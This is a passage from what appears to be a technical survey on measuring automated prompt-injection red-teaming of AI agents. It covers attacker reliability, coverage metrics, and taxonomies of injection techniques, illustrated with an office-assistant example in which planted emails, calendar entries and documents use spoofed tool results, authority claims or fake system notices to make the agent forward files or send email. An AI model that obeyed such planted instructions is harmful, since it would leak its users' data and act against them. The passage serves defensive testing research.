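The attacker model also behaves differently from run to run. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026), four models each attacked the same server 100 times. The server had three known weaknesses: a web shop open to SQL injection, a login with a weak password and a file service that let anyone in. Each run allowed up to 25 rounds of issuing a command and reading the result.

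| Attacker model | Runs that exploited all three weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 of 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 of 100 |

A tester who ran Qwen once would have had a 75% chance of missing at least one weakness, and in 21 of its 100 runs Qwen exploited none. GPT-4o-mini went through the stages of the attack in 98 different sequences over 100 runs. Erdem notes that earlier studies of this kind typically made one to ten runs per model.

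The target was ordinary software with fixed weaknesses, so nearly all of this variation came from the attacker. An AI application adds its own randomness, so testing the office assistant may take even more runs. Because the attacker models are old, the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

Technical faults can also distort a result. In this study, Claude's provider was overloaded, which cut short 39 of Claude's 100 runs. An earlier draft of the paper classified these errors as refusals by the model. The attack succeeded in all 61 completed runs, so the attack success rate against Claude is 61% if interrupted runs count as failures and 100% if they are excluded. Testers should repeat interrupted runs, or at least report how many there were.

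### Comparing attackers at equal compute

Attackers that make the same number of attempts can still use very different amounts of compute. When Damianakis and Psounis compared AUTOPI with CtH and with PIMiner, which draws on a library of strategies it has built in advance, they gave each attacker about the same total compute for the whole of AgentDojo. They measured compute by counting the tokens that the models generated and converting them into seconds of graphics processor (GPU) time.

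| Attacker | GPU-seconds per attempt, without training | Maximum attempts per scenario at equal compute |
|---|---|---|
| AUTOPI (full version) | 0.6 | 529 |
| CtH | 1.8 | 41 |
| PIMiner | 14.4 | 32 |

The number of attempts is not exactly proportional to the compute used, because attackers stop at different points, PIMiner's attempts grow longer as it proceeds, and CtH also needs compute for training. Rankings can reverse depending on whether methods are compared on their first attempt or at equal compute. On the first attempt, PIMiner broke 31.9% of scenarios and AUTOPI's starting text broke 10.4%, but at equal compute, a version of AUTOPI that keeps refining that text broke 68.2% and PIMiner broke 57.3%.

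Training compute is harder to assign to individual attempts. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that training CtH took at least 78 GPU-hours, which adds about 2.8 GPU-seconds to each of the 99,000 attempts in their experiments. A tester who made only 10,000 attempts would add about 28 GPU-seconds to each, while one who reused the attacker for years could almost ignore the training compute.

Comparing attacks at equal compute suits a developer with a fixed budget who wants to find as many weaknesses as possible. Comparing them at an equal number of attempts is more informative about an outside attacker, who may have plenty of compute but risks discovery with every suspicious invitation.

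### Goals the target cannot complete

Even a perfect attacker may not reach a 100% success rate, because the target can't carry out some of the goals. The office assistant might fail to book a complicated trip for a stranger simply because it is bad at booking trips.

Damianakis and Psounis estimate this ceiling by giving the attacker's goal to the target directly, as if it were the user's own request. They run each goal 50 times and calculate the share of scenarios in which the target completes the goal at least once. Suppose the office assistant can complete the goals in 80 of 100 scenarios, and an attacker breaks 40 of those 80. The ASR is 40% across all 100 scenarios, but 50% across the 80 feasible ones.

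The ceiling is only an estimate, because a target may refuse a harmful request from a user but carry out the same action when an injection disguises it as part of another task. An attack can therefore succeed on a goal that seemed impossible. The ceiling also applies only to the current model. If a more capable model replaces it, some of the 20 goals that were out of reach may become possible, so the tester should run those scenarios again.

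## Measuring how much of the application was tested

A tester can write coverage as a fraction:

coverage = listed items the test dealt with / all listed items

The tester chooses both parts of the fraction. The same tests give lower coverage when the list is longer, as the map of the office assistant showed. The numerator depends on what the tester counts as dealing with an item.

### Planned, exercised and successfully attacked

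A tester can count an item as covered once there is a scenario for it (planned coverage), once a run reaches it (exercised coverage), or only once an attack on it succeeds (success coverage). Planned coverage is the most likely to overstate how much was tested. For example, a scenario may place an attack in an attachment, but the assistant may answer from the email body and never open the file.

It is better to count a route from a source to an action tool as exercised when planted text enters the context while the tool is available, even if the assistant never calls the tool. A robust assistant won't call the email tool when planted text tells it to, so a tester who waited for that call would never count the route.

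Suppose one tester tests all twenty of the office assistant's routes, then repeats the same tests after the developer has made the assistant safer. A second tester hastily checks the original version.

| | Thorough test, original assistant | Thorough test, safer assistant | Hasty test, original assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes planned | 20 of 20 (100%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Routes exercised | 18 of 20 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
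| Routes successfully attacked | 9 of 20 (45%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |

The thorough test of the safer assistant and the hasty test of the original have the same success coverage for opposite reasons. Success coverage is a product:

success coverage = exercised coverage × share of exercised items with a successful attack

The 10% is 90% × 11% for the safer assistant and 15% × 67% for the hasty test. The second factor shrinks as a target becomes safer, and it reaches zero for a target that resists every attack, however thorough the testing. Success coverage alone therefore can't show that a test was thorough, but it does show a developer where attacks work and allows a fair comparison of two attackers on the same target.

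Using ASPIRE, He and colleagues found 96 unique vulnerabilities in the undefended agent and between 78 and 89 when one of three defences was active. But with Spotlighting, the number of action tools that ASPIRE successfully attacked rose from 52 to 58, perhaps because it responded to the defence by choosing different tests.

Some researchers call success coverage simply "coverage". Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use this formula:

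coverage = (1/k) · Σ 1[max V_j > τ_j]

Here k is the number of threat categories, V_j is a detector's score for category j, and τ_j is the threshold above which that score counts as a vulnerability. A category adds to the total only if at least one attack scores above τ_j. The researchers tested GPT-OSS-20B and report 47 vulnerabilities and full coverage of six categories. Full coverage would have been impossible if the model had been safe in one of the six. Damianakis and Psounis also count only successes when they measure the range of techniques an attacker uses.

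### Sources and tools

The simplest list contains the application's tools. *AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on retesting agents after changes, defines tool coverage as the share of available tools that the tests call, so tests that call three of an agent's ten tools have 30% coverage. A single trivial call counts as much as many varied ones, so one harmless inbox search would cover the office assistant's search tool.

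Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *X-AgentRed*, applied this measure to a simulated collection of 30 services with 914 tools:

C(k) = |U₁ ∪ U₂ ∪ … ∪ U_k| / 914

U_i is the set of tools the agent called in run i, and ∪ counts each tool once, however many runs used it. Tools called in failed attacks count too, so this is exercised coverage. In each scenario, an honest user makes an ordinary request that could lead to harm as the agent moves information between services. Injections are one of several possible causes. The researchers generated 250 scenarios for each of four models.

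| Target's model | Scenarios that caused harm | Tools exercised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.6% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 47.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.6% | 43.8% |

GLM-5.2 caused harm four times as often as Claude Opus 4.8, but their tool coverage differed by less than seven percentage points. Tool coverage, unlike success coverage, therefore lets a tester report roughly equal thoroughness for two models with very different levels of safety.

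Higher success also did not always mean higher coverage when Jung and colleagues compared attack methods. STAC, which chains harmless-looking tool calls, caused harm in 10.5% of scenarios on average and used 13.9% of the tools. A jailbreak method called TRACE (unrelated to the training method of the same name) caused harm in only 2.7% of scenarios but used 23.7% of the tools. X-AgentRed scored highest on both measures, with 19.2% and 41.5%, but its runs averaged 23.2 tool calls against 7.8 for STAC, which gave it more chances to use a new tool. Still, more than half of the 914 tools remained unused on every target.

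He et al. report much higher figures for ASPIRE, at 98.4% of tools and 100% of environments (the places where an attacker's text can go). Both figures measure success coverage, and the tool figure includes only access tools.

| List | Items with a successful attack | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 27 of 27 | 100% |
| Access tools | 60 of 61 | 98.4% |
| Action tools | 52 of 90 | 57.8% |

ASPIRE reached 112 of the 151 tools of both kinds, or 74.2%. It did worst in AgentDyn's shopping and GitHub applications, where it reached 7 of 23 and 10 of 24 action tools, respectively.

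Testing can also cover every place where attacks enter but miss some of the routes from those places to the actions. Pairing every environment with every action tool in the same application gives 371 routes across the seven applications. If each of ASPIRE's 96 unique vulnerabilities used one action tool, together they covered at most 96 routes, or 26%. Some of the 371 routes may be impossible in practice, so the true share could be higher, but it would still be far from 100%.

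### Tool-call paths and risk outcomes

A path is the sequence of tools an agent calls during a run. An application has a fixed number of tools but no fixed number of paths, because the agent can always make another call. To calculate a fraction, the tester has to set a maximum length and decide which paths belong on the list:

path coverage = distinct listed paths exercised / all listed paths up to the maximum length

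The office assistant's nine tools allow 729 sequences of three calls. If the tests exercise 60 of them, coverage is 8%. But only 180 of the 729 begin with an access tool and end with an action tool. If all 60 tested sequences are of this kind, and the tester counts only those 180, the same tests cover 33%.

SIRAJ, the Microsoft system that generates tests from an agent's definition, is designed to produce many different paths. Zhou and colleagues measured it by counting distinct paths, without dividing by a total. They also counted risk outcomes, which are specific harms within a broad category, such as leaking a password within the category of leaking private information.

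SIRAJ generates tests in two steps. A language model first reads the agent's tools and lists six risk outcomes for a category. It then writes five tests for each outcome, one at a time. The model sees the earlier tests for that outcome and has to write one that uses a different tool path or kind of malicious content. SIRAJ generated 1,920 tests this way, covering 16 agents and four categories per agent. The table shows averages for one agent and one category.

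| Method | Tests | Distinct tool paths |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench, a fixed benchmark | About 7 | 5.8 |
| One step, each test written independently | 30 | 15.6 |
| Two steps, each test written independently | 30 | 18.3 |
| SIRAJ | 30 | 28.4 |

Listing the outcomes first helped a little, but most of the gain came from showing the model its earlier tests. SIRAJ produced nearly twice as many distinct paths as the one-step method with the same number of tests. It also had more distinct paths than Agent-SafetyBench, mostly because it had more tests. When Zhou and colleagues reduced SIRAJ's set to the benchmark's size, SIRAJ had 6.6 distinct paths and the benchmark had 5.8.

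SIRAJ's reported gain in risk outcomes, about 2.5 times, depends on asking the model to list more of them. The one-step method's 30 tests already contained 6.68 distinct outcomes on average, so SIRAJ could not have exceeded that with the six outcomes of the main experiment. In a separate test, the researchers had the model list up to 15, and the number of distinct outcomes kept growing.

SIRAJ's path counts also measure planned coverage, because the generator predicts the path each test will produce and the agent may take a different one. In a check of successful attacks on a GPT-5-mini agent, the agent completed the whole predicted path in 63.5% of cases and made at least 80% of the predicted calls in most of the others. If the 63.5% rate held for all the tests, about 18 of the 28.4 paths would have run in full. The rate may be lower for failed attacks, since a refusal often ends the path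 early.

X-AgentRed suggests a list that is easier to complete. For each tool, a language model describes what the tool needs before it can run, what it changes and what harm it could do. The system then links two tools if the first can supply something the second needs. For example, a tool that creates documents can supply the document that a sharing tool needs. The system linked 29,367 of about 835,000 ordered pairs of tools, or 3.5%. To build a scenario, it starts from a tool that could cause harm and follows random links backwards.

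A tester could report the share of those links that the tests exercised. The total is finite and excludes pairs with no practical connection. But a language model identifies the links, and each real link it misses inflates the coverage figure.

### A matrix of aims and techniques

Lists of tools and paths differ between applications, so they can't show what whole benchmarks leave out. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues audited several public benchmarks in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (May 2026) by placing them on one matrix. They used a language model to extract attacks from 932 research papers and sorted them into a catalogue of 507 types, including 106 that they added because none of the papers mentioned them.

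The matrix has four rows for the attacker's goal and six columns for the technique. Each column corresponds to the defence that the technique gets around. For example, obfuscation gets around input filters, and indirect injection gets around the boundary between trusted and untrusted text. The three main benchmarks were HarmBench for jailbreaks, and InjecAgent and AgentDojo for injections.

| Attacker's aim | Conflicting instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images or audio | Indirect injection | Model internals |
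|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | HarmBench (partly) | HarmBench | HarmBench | HarmBench (partly) | – | – |
| Hijacking tools | – | – | – | – | InjecAgent, AgentDojo | – |
| Stealing information | – | – | – | – | InjecAgent, AgentDojo | – |
| Disrupting the service | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The benchmarks cover at most 6 of the 24 cells (25%), or 4 without the two that HarmBench covers only partly. Three further jailbreak benchmarks covered no additional cells.

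In Iyer and colleagues' matrix, HarmBench shares no cells with the other two main benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. Those two cover the same two cells, which contradicts the paper's claim that none of the three overlap. A developer therefore can't use a good result on HarmBench to confirm a good result on AgentDojo.

None of the benchmarks tests attacks that disrupt a service, although published attacks have made reasoning models generate up to 46 times as many tokens as usual. An attacker could try something similar by emailing the office assistant an endless task to run up the developer's bill. Running every AgentDojo scenario would not show whether this attack works.

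The 25% figure treats all cells as equally important. A general formula lets the tester choose other weights:

weighted coverage = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here cᵢ is 1 if a benchmark covers cell i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the cell's weight. If each cell is weighted by the number of attack types in it, HarmBench's coverage rises to about 80%, because 377 of the 507 types are meant to produce harmful output and most of those are in cells HarmBench covers.

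Iyer and colleagues object that this weighting treats the most studied attacks as the most dangerous. Only 27 types of attack aim to disrupt a service, and they think the number is low because few people have studied such attacks. Running more jailbreak tests does not protect an application that is vulnerable to service disruption.

Their objection is sound, but equal weights also assume that every cell matters equally. Many attacks on a model's internals require access to its parameters, which a stranger emailing the office assistant doesn't have. Without the column for model internals, the benchmarks cover 6 of 20 cells, or 30%. A developer could instead weight each cell by the damage an attack of that kind might cause in their application, and publish the weights with the result.

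The boundaries between cells are also uncertain. Two people who classified the same 115 attacks chose the same cell for 86.1% of them. The catalogue has no attack type for stealing information through indirect injection, even though both agent benchmarks test it and researchers have demonstrated it on ChatGPT and Gemini. Those attacks probably fall under tool hijacking.

### Using a benchmark's own rules to find its gaps

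Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, look for a benchmark's gaps without a fixed set of categories. Their tool, SafeAudit, turns the benchmark's test cases into short rules, each specific enough to prevent the failure that a case exposes. It generates new tests for the same tools and adds the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time. After each rule, it drops the tests that the agent now passes. The result is an uncovered rate:

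uncovered rate = tests still unsafe after all the rules / all new tests

The new tests involve honest users whose requests are ambiguous or careless, so they test for unsafe tool use more than for attacks. In Agent-SafetyBench's email environment, 56.4% of SafeAudit's 500 tests remained unsafe for an agent using GPT-4o-mini. The figure was 40.0% for tests from a version of SIRAJ that the researchers adapted for the comparison.

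The rate depends on the agent's model as well as the benchmark. It was only 9.8% with GPT-5 in the same email environment. A stronger model can apply a rule to situations that the rule doesn't mention, so the benchmark seems more complete even though its test cases are the same. Rates for two benchmarks are comparable only if they come from the same target model. Chen and colleagues don't claim to measure complete coverage, because the number of possible unsafe interactions is unlimited.

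### Directions in the model's activations

Another approach looks inside the model. Engineers who test small neural networks sometimes use neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons that the test inputs activate. This works poorly for the safety of language models, because harmless texts on different subjects also activate different neurons. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, therefore measure only activity related to safety, in four steps:

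1. Give the model 100 harmful prompts from a range of categories and record the activations in its middle layers. This is the calibration set.
2. Use principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the 64 directions along which these activations vary most.
3. Measure how strongly each test prompt activates each direction.
4. Count a direction as covered if at least one test prompt activates it above a threshold.

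The strength of activation in the third step is:

f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ)

Here h(x) is the model's activation for prompt x, μ is the average over the calibration set, and v_j is direction j. The basic coverage measure is then:

coverage = number of directions where f_j(x) > ε for some test prompt / 64

The constant ε is the threshold. RACC has five other measures. One counts the directions that are among the strongest for at least one prompt, and another counts the different levels of strength that the prompts reach along each direction. The other three count pairs of directions that are active together, groups of similar prompts, and groups with a prompt far from the centre.

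Wei and colleagues tested whether these measures increase when useful prompts are added. They added different kinds of prompt to a set of harmful prompts from the SorryBench benchmark. The table gives the relative change in coverage, averaged over three models and all the measures of each type.

| Prompts added | Change in RACC coverage | Change in neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.8% |
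| Rewordings of prompts already in the set | +1.7% | +7.8% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% |

A tester could raise neuron coverage most by adding harmless prompts, which don't test safety, but adding them barely changed RACC coverage. In sets of 100 prompts from another benchmark, increasing the number of harm categories from two to ten raised RACC coverage by 52.2% but neuron coverage by only 1.1%.

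The calibration set determines what RACC can measure. Prompts from categories outside the set scored 25.1% lower than prompts from categories inside it, so a harm left out of the set may barely affect the score. The threshold also matters, because the same threshold can give very different scores on different models. At one threshold, the original SorryBench prompts covered 49% of the directions in Llama 2 7B and 99% in Qwen2.5 7B. Better tests could hardly raise Qwen's score at that threshold, and comparing the two models' scores would be misleading.

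RACC needs access to the model's activations, so a developer who builds the office assistant on a commercial model through an API usually can't calculate it, although the company that made the model could. The evidence for RACC comes from jailbreaks on four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, all much smaller and older than the leading ones. These results may not carry over to injections, because a request to forward a file looks harmless and might not register along directions drawn from harmful prompts. To use RACC for the office assistant, a tester would have to build a calibration set from injections and check that successful ones raise the score.

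### Covering combinations of conditions

Separate lists can all reach 100% while most combinations of their items remain untested. An attack on the office assistant involves at least five choices:

| Feature | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Email bodies, calendar entries, shared documents, web pages, attachments | 5 |
| Action | Send email, create event, edit document, save memory | 4 |
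| Technique | Six broad classes | 6 |
| Medium | Text, image, audio | 3 |
| Timing | Harm in the same session or in a later one | 2 |

The options form 5 × 4 × 6 × 3 × 2 = 720 combinations, so trying each one ten times would take 7,200 runs. Six tests would be enough to use every option at least once, and the tester could then report 100% coverage of sources, actions, techniques, media and timings after trying 0.8% of the combinations.

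Software engineers often compromise with pairwise testing, in which they choose tests so that every pair of options from two different features appears together at least once. This works well for ordinary software because many faults depend on only one or two settings. The office assistant has 155 such pairs, and each test covers ten of them. For example, a test that uses an image in an attachment to make the assistant send an email covers the pairs attachment–image, attachment–email and image–email, along with seven pairs that involve its technique or timing.

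Pairwise testing needs at least 30 tests here, because the two longest lists, six techniques and five sources, form 30 pairs and each test can cover only one of them. A suitable arrangement of 30 tests covers all 155 pairs with 4% of the combinations.

In the real assistant, some sources can't carry every medium. If only attachments can contain audio and calendar entries accept only text, as in the earlier example, 480 combinations and 150 pairs remain, but the minimum number of tests rises to at least 32. Pairing audio with all six techniques takes six tests with attachments, and attachments also need one test with text and one with an image. The other four sources need six tests each, for a total of 8 + 24 = 32. A tester who ignores these limits may plan a test with audio in a calendar entry. That test can't run, and the other nine pairs it was meant to cover may also go untested.

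The tester should calculate the final figure from the records of the runs:

pairwise coverage = pairs exercised / possible pairs

If the assistant never opened the attachment in one of the tests, that test exercised none of its pairs.

### What pairwise testing misses

Some weaknesses appear only when three conditions are met at once. For example, the assistant might obey a false system notice only when the notice is in a shared document and asks for an edit to that document. There are 120 combinations of technique, source and action, and a set of 32 tests includes at most 32 of them, or 27%. The tester could therefore report 100% pairwise coverage and still be more likely than not to miss this weakness. Covering every combination of three options would take at least 120 tests.

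A pair also counts as covered after a single failed attempt with one wording, which is only weak evidence that the assistant resists such attacks.

A pairwise test set can also miss attacks that depend on the order of steps. The assistant's editing tool works only on a document that is already open. If the assistant reads a malicious calendar entry and immediately tries to edit the document, the attack fails if the document isn't open yet but may succeed if the assistant opened it beforehand. Both runs have the same source, action, technique, medium and timing, so the test set treats them as identical.

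The tester can add the order of sources to the list of features, but this greatly increases the number of combinations. Five sources form 20 ordered pairs of different sources. Replacing the five single sources with these pairs raises the total from 720 to 2,880 combinations, and the minimum for pairwise testing from 30 tests to 120. Longer chains would add many more. Pairwise testing is therefore best suited to attacks that use one source and one action. For longer chains, the tester needs a separate list of paths, drawn from the map of the application, and should report coverage of that list separately.

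## Measuring and widening the range of attack techniques

A test plan can assign a technique to every test, but an attacker model that writes its own text often reuses whatever worked before. If a tester reports 500 successful attacks on the office assistant, they may all use the same trick.

### Why attackers repeat themselves

Suppose a claim of authority works in 40% of the office assistant's scenarios and a forged tool result works in 20%. An attacker that always claims authority earns an average reward of 0.4 per attempt. If it splits its attempts equally between the two techniques, the average falls to 0.3. Training for success alone therefore pushes it toward claiming authority, even if forged tool results would work in scenarios where claiming authority fails.

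Damianakis and Psounis found this kind of narrowing in all three attackers they compared with AUTOPI. 95% of the successful attacks by CtH, the trained attacker from *Climbing the Hill*, argued that the target had an obligation to act, as well as claiming authority. PIMiner's three most common techniques appeared in 93%, 74% and 72% of its successes. Narrowing also occurs without reinforcement learning. AutoDojo involves no training and has a language model improve its injections over many attempts, but five techniques each appeared in at least 76% of its successes.

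### Rewards for different wording

A developer can try to prevent this by also rewarding the attacker for variety. With RL-Hammer, Wen and colleagues tested bonuses for injections that shared few words and for injections with distant embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). According to *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker earned these bonuses by changing capitalization and wording or by adding irrelevant text at the start, while keeping the same strategy.

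An attack's wording is a poor indicator of its technique. Two injections that both claim authority may share few words if one concerns an invoice and the other a meeting. Moving a claim of authority from plain prose into a forged system message changes the technique but leaves nearly all the words the same.

PISmith's bonus for varied output has a similar weakness. It rewards variety in individual tokens, and the attacker can settle on one strategy once the bonus shrinks.

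*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (Beutel et al., 2024) describes an attacker that writes a series of attacks and receives a higher reward for those that differ from its earlier ones. For indirect injections, this raised measured diversity almost to the level of attacks from a model prompted with a single example. The researchers also published sample attacks because they found diversity hard to measure.

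### PIAtlas

Comparing the range of techniques that different attackers use requires a fixed list. Damianakis and Psounis provide one, PIAtlas, in *SoK*. It has 6 classes, which divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. PIAtlas classifies an injection by how the attacker builds the text around a given request.

The classes come from a simplified account of how a model handles an instruction. In this account, the model reads the text, attributes it to a source, recognises an instruction and ranks it against others, weighs the reasons to comply, judges the request in context, and chooses the form of its response. An attacker can interfere with each step by changing a different part of the text.

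| Class | What the attacker changes | Techniques | Example with the office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 7 | An invitation presents forwarding a file as part of preparing for the meeting |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | 5 | A calendar description imitates a tool result |
| Obfuscation | How readable the text is | 8 | An email gives the instruction in another language |
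| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 7 | The sender claims to be the head of finance |
| Scenario framing | The situation | 4 | A document tells the assistant that it is in a simulation |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | 3 | A web page forbids the assistant to ask for confirmation |

An injection can belong to several classes at once. In a set of 4,663 published attack templates, the median template combined two classes and three techniques. A language model assigned the labels, and one of the researchers also labelled a sample of 300 records. Their agreement scores were 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, out of a maximum of 1.

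By design, PIAtlas does not classify attacks by how the text reaches the model, what the attacker wants or how the attacker found the text. An instruction therefore stays in the same class whether it arrives in an email or a picture, and the list excludes adversarial patches with no readable words. A tester who covers every technique in PIAtlas may still have tried only one source and one action, so testers also need the lists of routes from the previous section.

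### How far the classes are conjecture

Damianakis and Psounis call the six classes a heuristic approximation. They accept that some could reasonably be merged, such as social engineering and scenario framing, and they would add a class if they found attacks that work in a way none of the six covers. To check for gaps, they examined 1,488 categories from 44 earlier classification schemes. Of these, 779 fitted at least one class, and the rest described other things, such as delivery or the attacker's goal. None required a seventh class. But the researchers did the sorting themselves, and the check can't rule out an undiscovered class because the earlier schemes describe known attacks.

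Damianakis and Psounis conjecture that successful injections form dense regions in the space of possible injections, one for each technique, and that small edits rarely cross the gaps between them. If so, a search that keeps editing one attack would stay in its region, and a tester would need to start a new search for each technique.

The evidence for these regions is mixed. The researchers grouped the 4,663 templates by their embeddings, using a model instructed to represent how a text is built. The groups agreed with the PIAtlas labels at 0.51, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Grouping the templates by source benchmark gave 0.40. Templates from different benchmarks with identical techniques almost never fell into the same group, so each benchmark's wording still strongly influenced the grouping. The conjecture is about successful attacks, but the researchers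 didn't select the templates for success.

Even if the classes need revision, they expose gaps in existing tests. None of AgentDojo's 36 templates uses scenario framing or output coercion, and only 8% use obfuscation. Obfuscation was much more common in LLMail-Inject, a competition to attack a simulated email assistant protected by several defences. It appeared in 69% of a sample of 4,000 attack templates from the competition, compared with 5% of the 4,663 published templates. Structural spoofing appeared in 76% of the competition sample and 35% of the published templates. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions in this competition and another one succeeded, so these figures are better evidence of what attackers tried than of what worked.

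### From Rainbow Teaming to AUTOPI

Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced for jailbreaks in 2024, is a precedent for searching every part of a fixed list. It keeps attacks in a grid, with risk categories along one side and attack styles along the other. Each cell holds the best attack found so far for that combination. The program picks an attack from the grid, has a language model rewrite it for a chosen cell, and replaces that cell's attack if a judge prefers the new version. A strong attack in one cell therefore doesn't stop the program from searching the others.

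AUTOPI uses PIAtlas as its list and searches it separately for every scenario. Its coverage strategy has three steps:

1. Seed. AUTOPI tries one fixed attack, which on AgentDojo is the benchmark's own handwritten template.
2. Sweep. For each sub-technique, the attacker model receives a definition, the user's task and the attacker's goal, and writes one short injection. AUTOPI's version of the list has 132 sub-techniques, because the researchers added an entry for a technique that had none.
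3. Refinement. For each injection that failed in the sweep, the attacker model writes up to three variants. It sees the judge's diagnoses and the earlier failed versions, and it has to keep to the same sub-technique.

This allows 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts per scenario. AUTOPI normally stops at the first success, but a tester can let it continue to find every technique that works in that scenario. The attacker model also receives the document that surrounded the injection in earlier runs, so it can match the style.

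A sweep is most useful when the tester has no good starting attack. AgentDojo's template broke none of the 41 scenarios in IPI Arena. With up to 529 attempts per scenario, rewriting that template broke 12, and the sweep with refinement broke 14. The sweep's lead is small, but on AgentDojo, where the template works well, rewriting it broke far more scenarios than the sweep did.

### Success and coverage on AgentDojo

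The table compares how the attackers perform against Qwen3.6-35B. AUTOPI appears three times, as the sweep with refinement, the sweep without refinement, and a strategy that only rewrites the seed.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques with a success | Sub-techniques with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOPI, sweep and refinement | 42.9% | 31 of 34 | 78 of 132 |
| AUTOPI, sweep only | 24.4% | 26 of 34 | 54 of 132 |
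| AUTOPI, rewriting the seed | 68.2% | 20 of 34 | 35 of 132 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 of 34 | 48 of 132 |
| CtH | 84.1% | 21 of 34 | 38 of 132 |

CtH's success rate in the table comes from the equal-compute comparison described earlier, but its count of 21 techniques comes from a longer run of up to 100 attempts, in which it broke 87.4% of scenarios. PIMiner's technique count also comes from a longer run. AUTOPI covered more techniques than either attacker, even though both had extra chances to use new ones.

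AUTOPI's own strategies show the same trade-off between success and coverage with the attacker model held constant. When the tool rewrote the seed, it used all 20 of its techniques within 100 attempts and added none in the next 500. The sweep with refinement succeeded with 24 techniques after 100 attempts and 31 after 529. A tester with enough compute can run both strategies, which together broke 70.6% of scenarios with 32 techniques.

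These counts depend on how the researchers labelled the attacks. Three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5, each given only the attack's text, labelled every successful injection, and a label counted if at least two calls agreed. Of the successful injections from the sweep, 78% showed the technique the attacker model had been told to use. Testers should therefore label the finished attacks instead of relying on the instructions that produced them.

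A technique with no recorded success may still work. AUTOPI started with the techniques its designers expected to work and left most kinds of obfuscation until near the end. Because it stopped at the first success, in many of the easier scenarios it never tried the later techniques.

### Equal samples and circularity

An attacker with more successes has more chances to show a new technique. Damianakis and Psounis therefore drew random samples of 98 successes from each attacker and counted the techniques in each sample. AUTOPI's sweep with refinement averaged 22.9 techniques, compared with 20.4 for PIMiner, 18.9 for AutoDojo and 16.5 for CtH. AUTOPI's lead over PIMiner was much smaller than in the full counts. When they left out scenarios that the handwritten seed could break and compared 132 successes from each attacker, the lead grew to 5.2 techniques (26.0 against 20.8).

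The ranking reverses in very small samples. With eight successes each on AgentDojo, PIMiner averaged 14.3 techniques and AUTOPI 10.1. PIMiner leads because each of its injections combines more techniques, but AUTOPI moves ahead at about 60 successes.

Even with equal samples, scoring AUTOPI on the taxonomy it writes from is circular. The researchers reply that the labels depend only on the text's content, and that a measure that uses no taxonomy also supports their result. For this measure, they replaced the attacker's goal in each injection with a placeholder and calculated the average distance between the injections' embeddings.

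That reply answers only part of the objection. When measured with the researchers' main embedding model over all scenarios, AUTOPI and PIMiner scored almost the same, at 0.47 and 0.45. With a second embedding model, PIMiner led. AUTOPI led with both models only when the researchers excluded scenarios that the seed could break. The main embedding model is also the one whose groups best matched the PIAtlas labels, so it is not a fully independent check. PIAtlas also gives no extra credit for inventing a technique missing from its list. Repeating the count with a different taxonomy would be a stronger test, but Damianakis and Psounis have not done this.

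On Claude Haiku 5.5, a more robust target, AUTOPI's coverage strategy broke 6 of 97 scenarios, CtH and PIMiner each broke 5, and the handwritten seed alone broke 4. The researchers describe AUTOPI's success rate as 20% to 50% higher than its rivals', but the difference is only one or two scenarios. AUTOPI's successes covered five classes, against four for CtH and two for PIMiner. One more success could change that order, so the result is weak evidence about which attacker covers more techniques on robust models.

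### Counts, entropy, Simpson and embedding distance

A technique count treats a technique that worked once the same as one that worked 500 times. Two standard measures of diversity take the balance into account:

normalised entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln n

Simpson index = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of successes that use class i, and n is the number of classes on the list. Normalised entropy runs from 0, when every success uses the same class, to 1, when the successes are spread evenly across all n classes. The Simpson index is the probability that two successes drawn at random with replacement use different classes.

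Suppose 90 of an attacker's 100 successes fall in one class and 5 in each of two others. The entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 2 × 0.05 ln 0.05) = 0.394, and dividing by ln 3 gives 0.36. The Simpson index is 1 − (0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.0025) = 0.185. The table compares this attacker with two others.

| Successes in each class | Classes covered | Normalised entropy | Simpson index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 5, 5 | 3 of 3 | 0.36 | 0.185 |
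| 50, 50, 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 34, 33, 33 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The first attacker covers more classes than the second but scores lower on both measures of balance. The first result is more useful for finding out which classes can break the assistant, because it shows that all three can. The second result may be better for building a training set if the developer needs many examples of each class, although it has none of the third.

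Low entropy can also reflect the target rather than the attacker. If the assistant resists two of the three classes almost completely, an attacker that tries all three equally often will still have most of its successes in the third. A tester should therefore record the attempts in each class as well as the successes.

Both formulas assume that each success has one label, but most injections combine several techniques. Damianakis and Psounis instead compare the sets of techniques in two injections, A and B, using the Jaccard distance:

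distance = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

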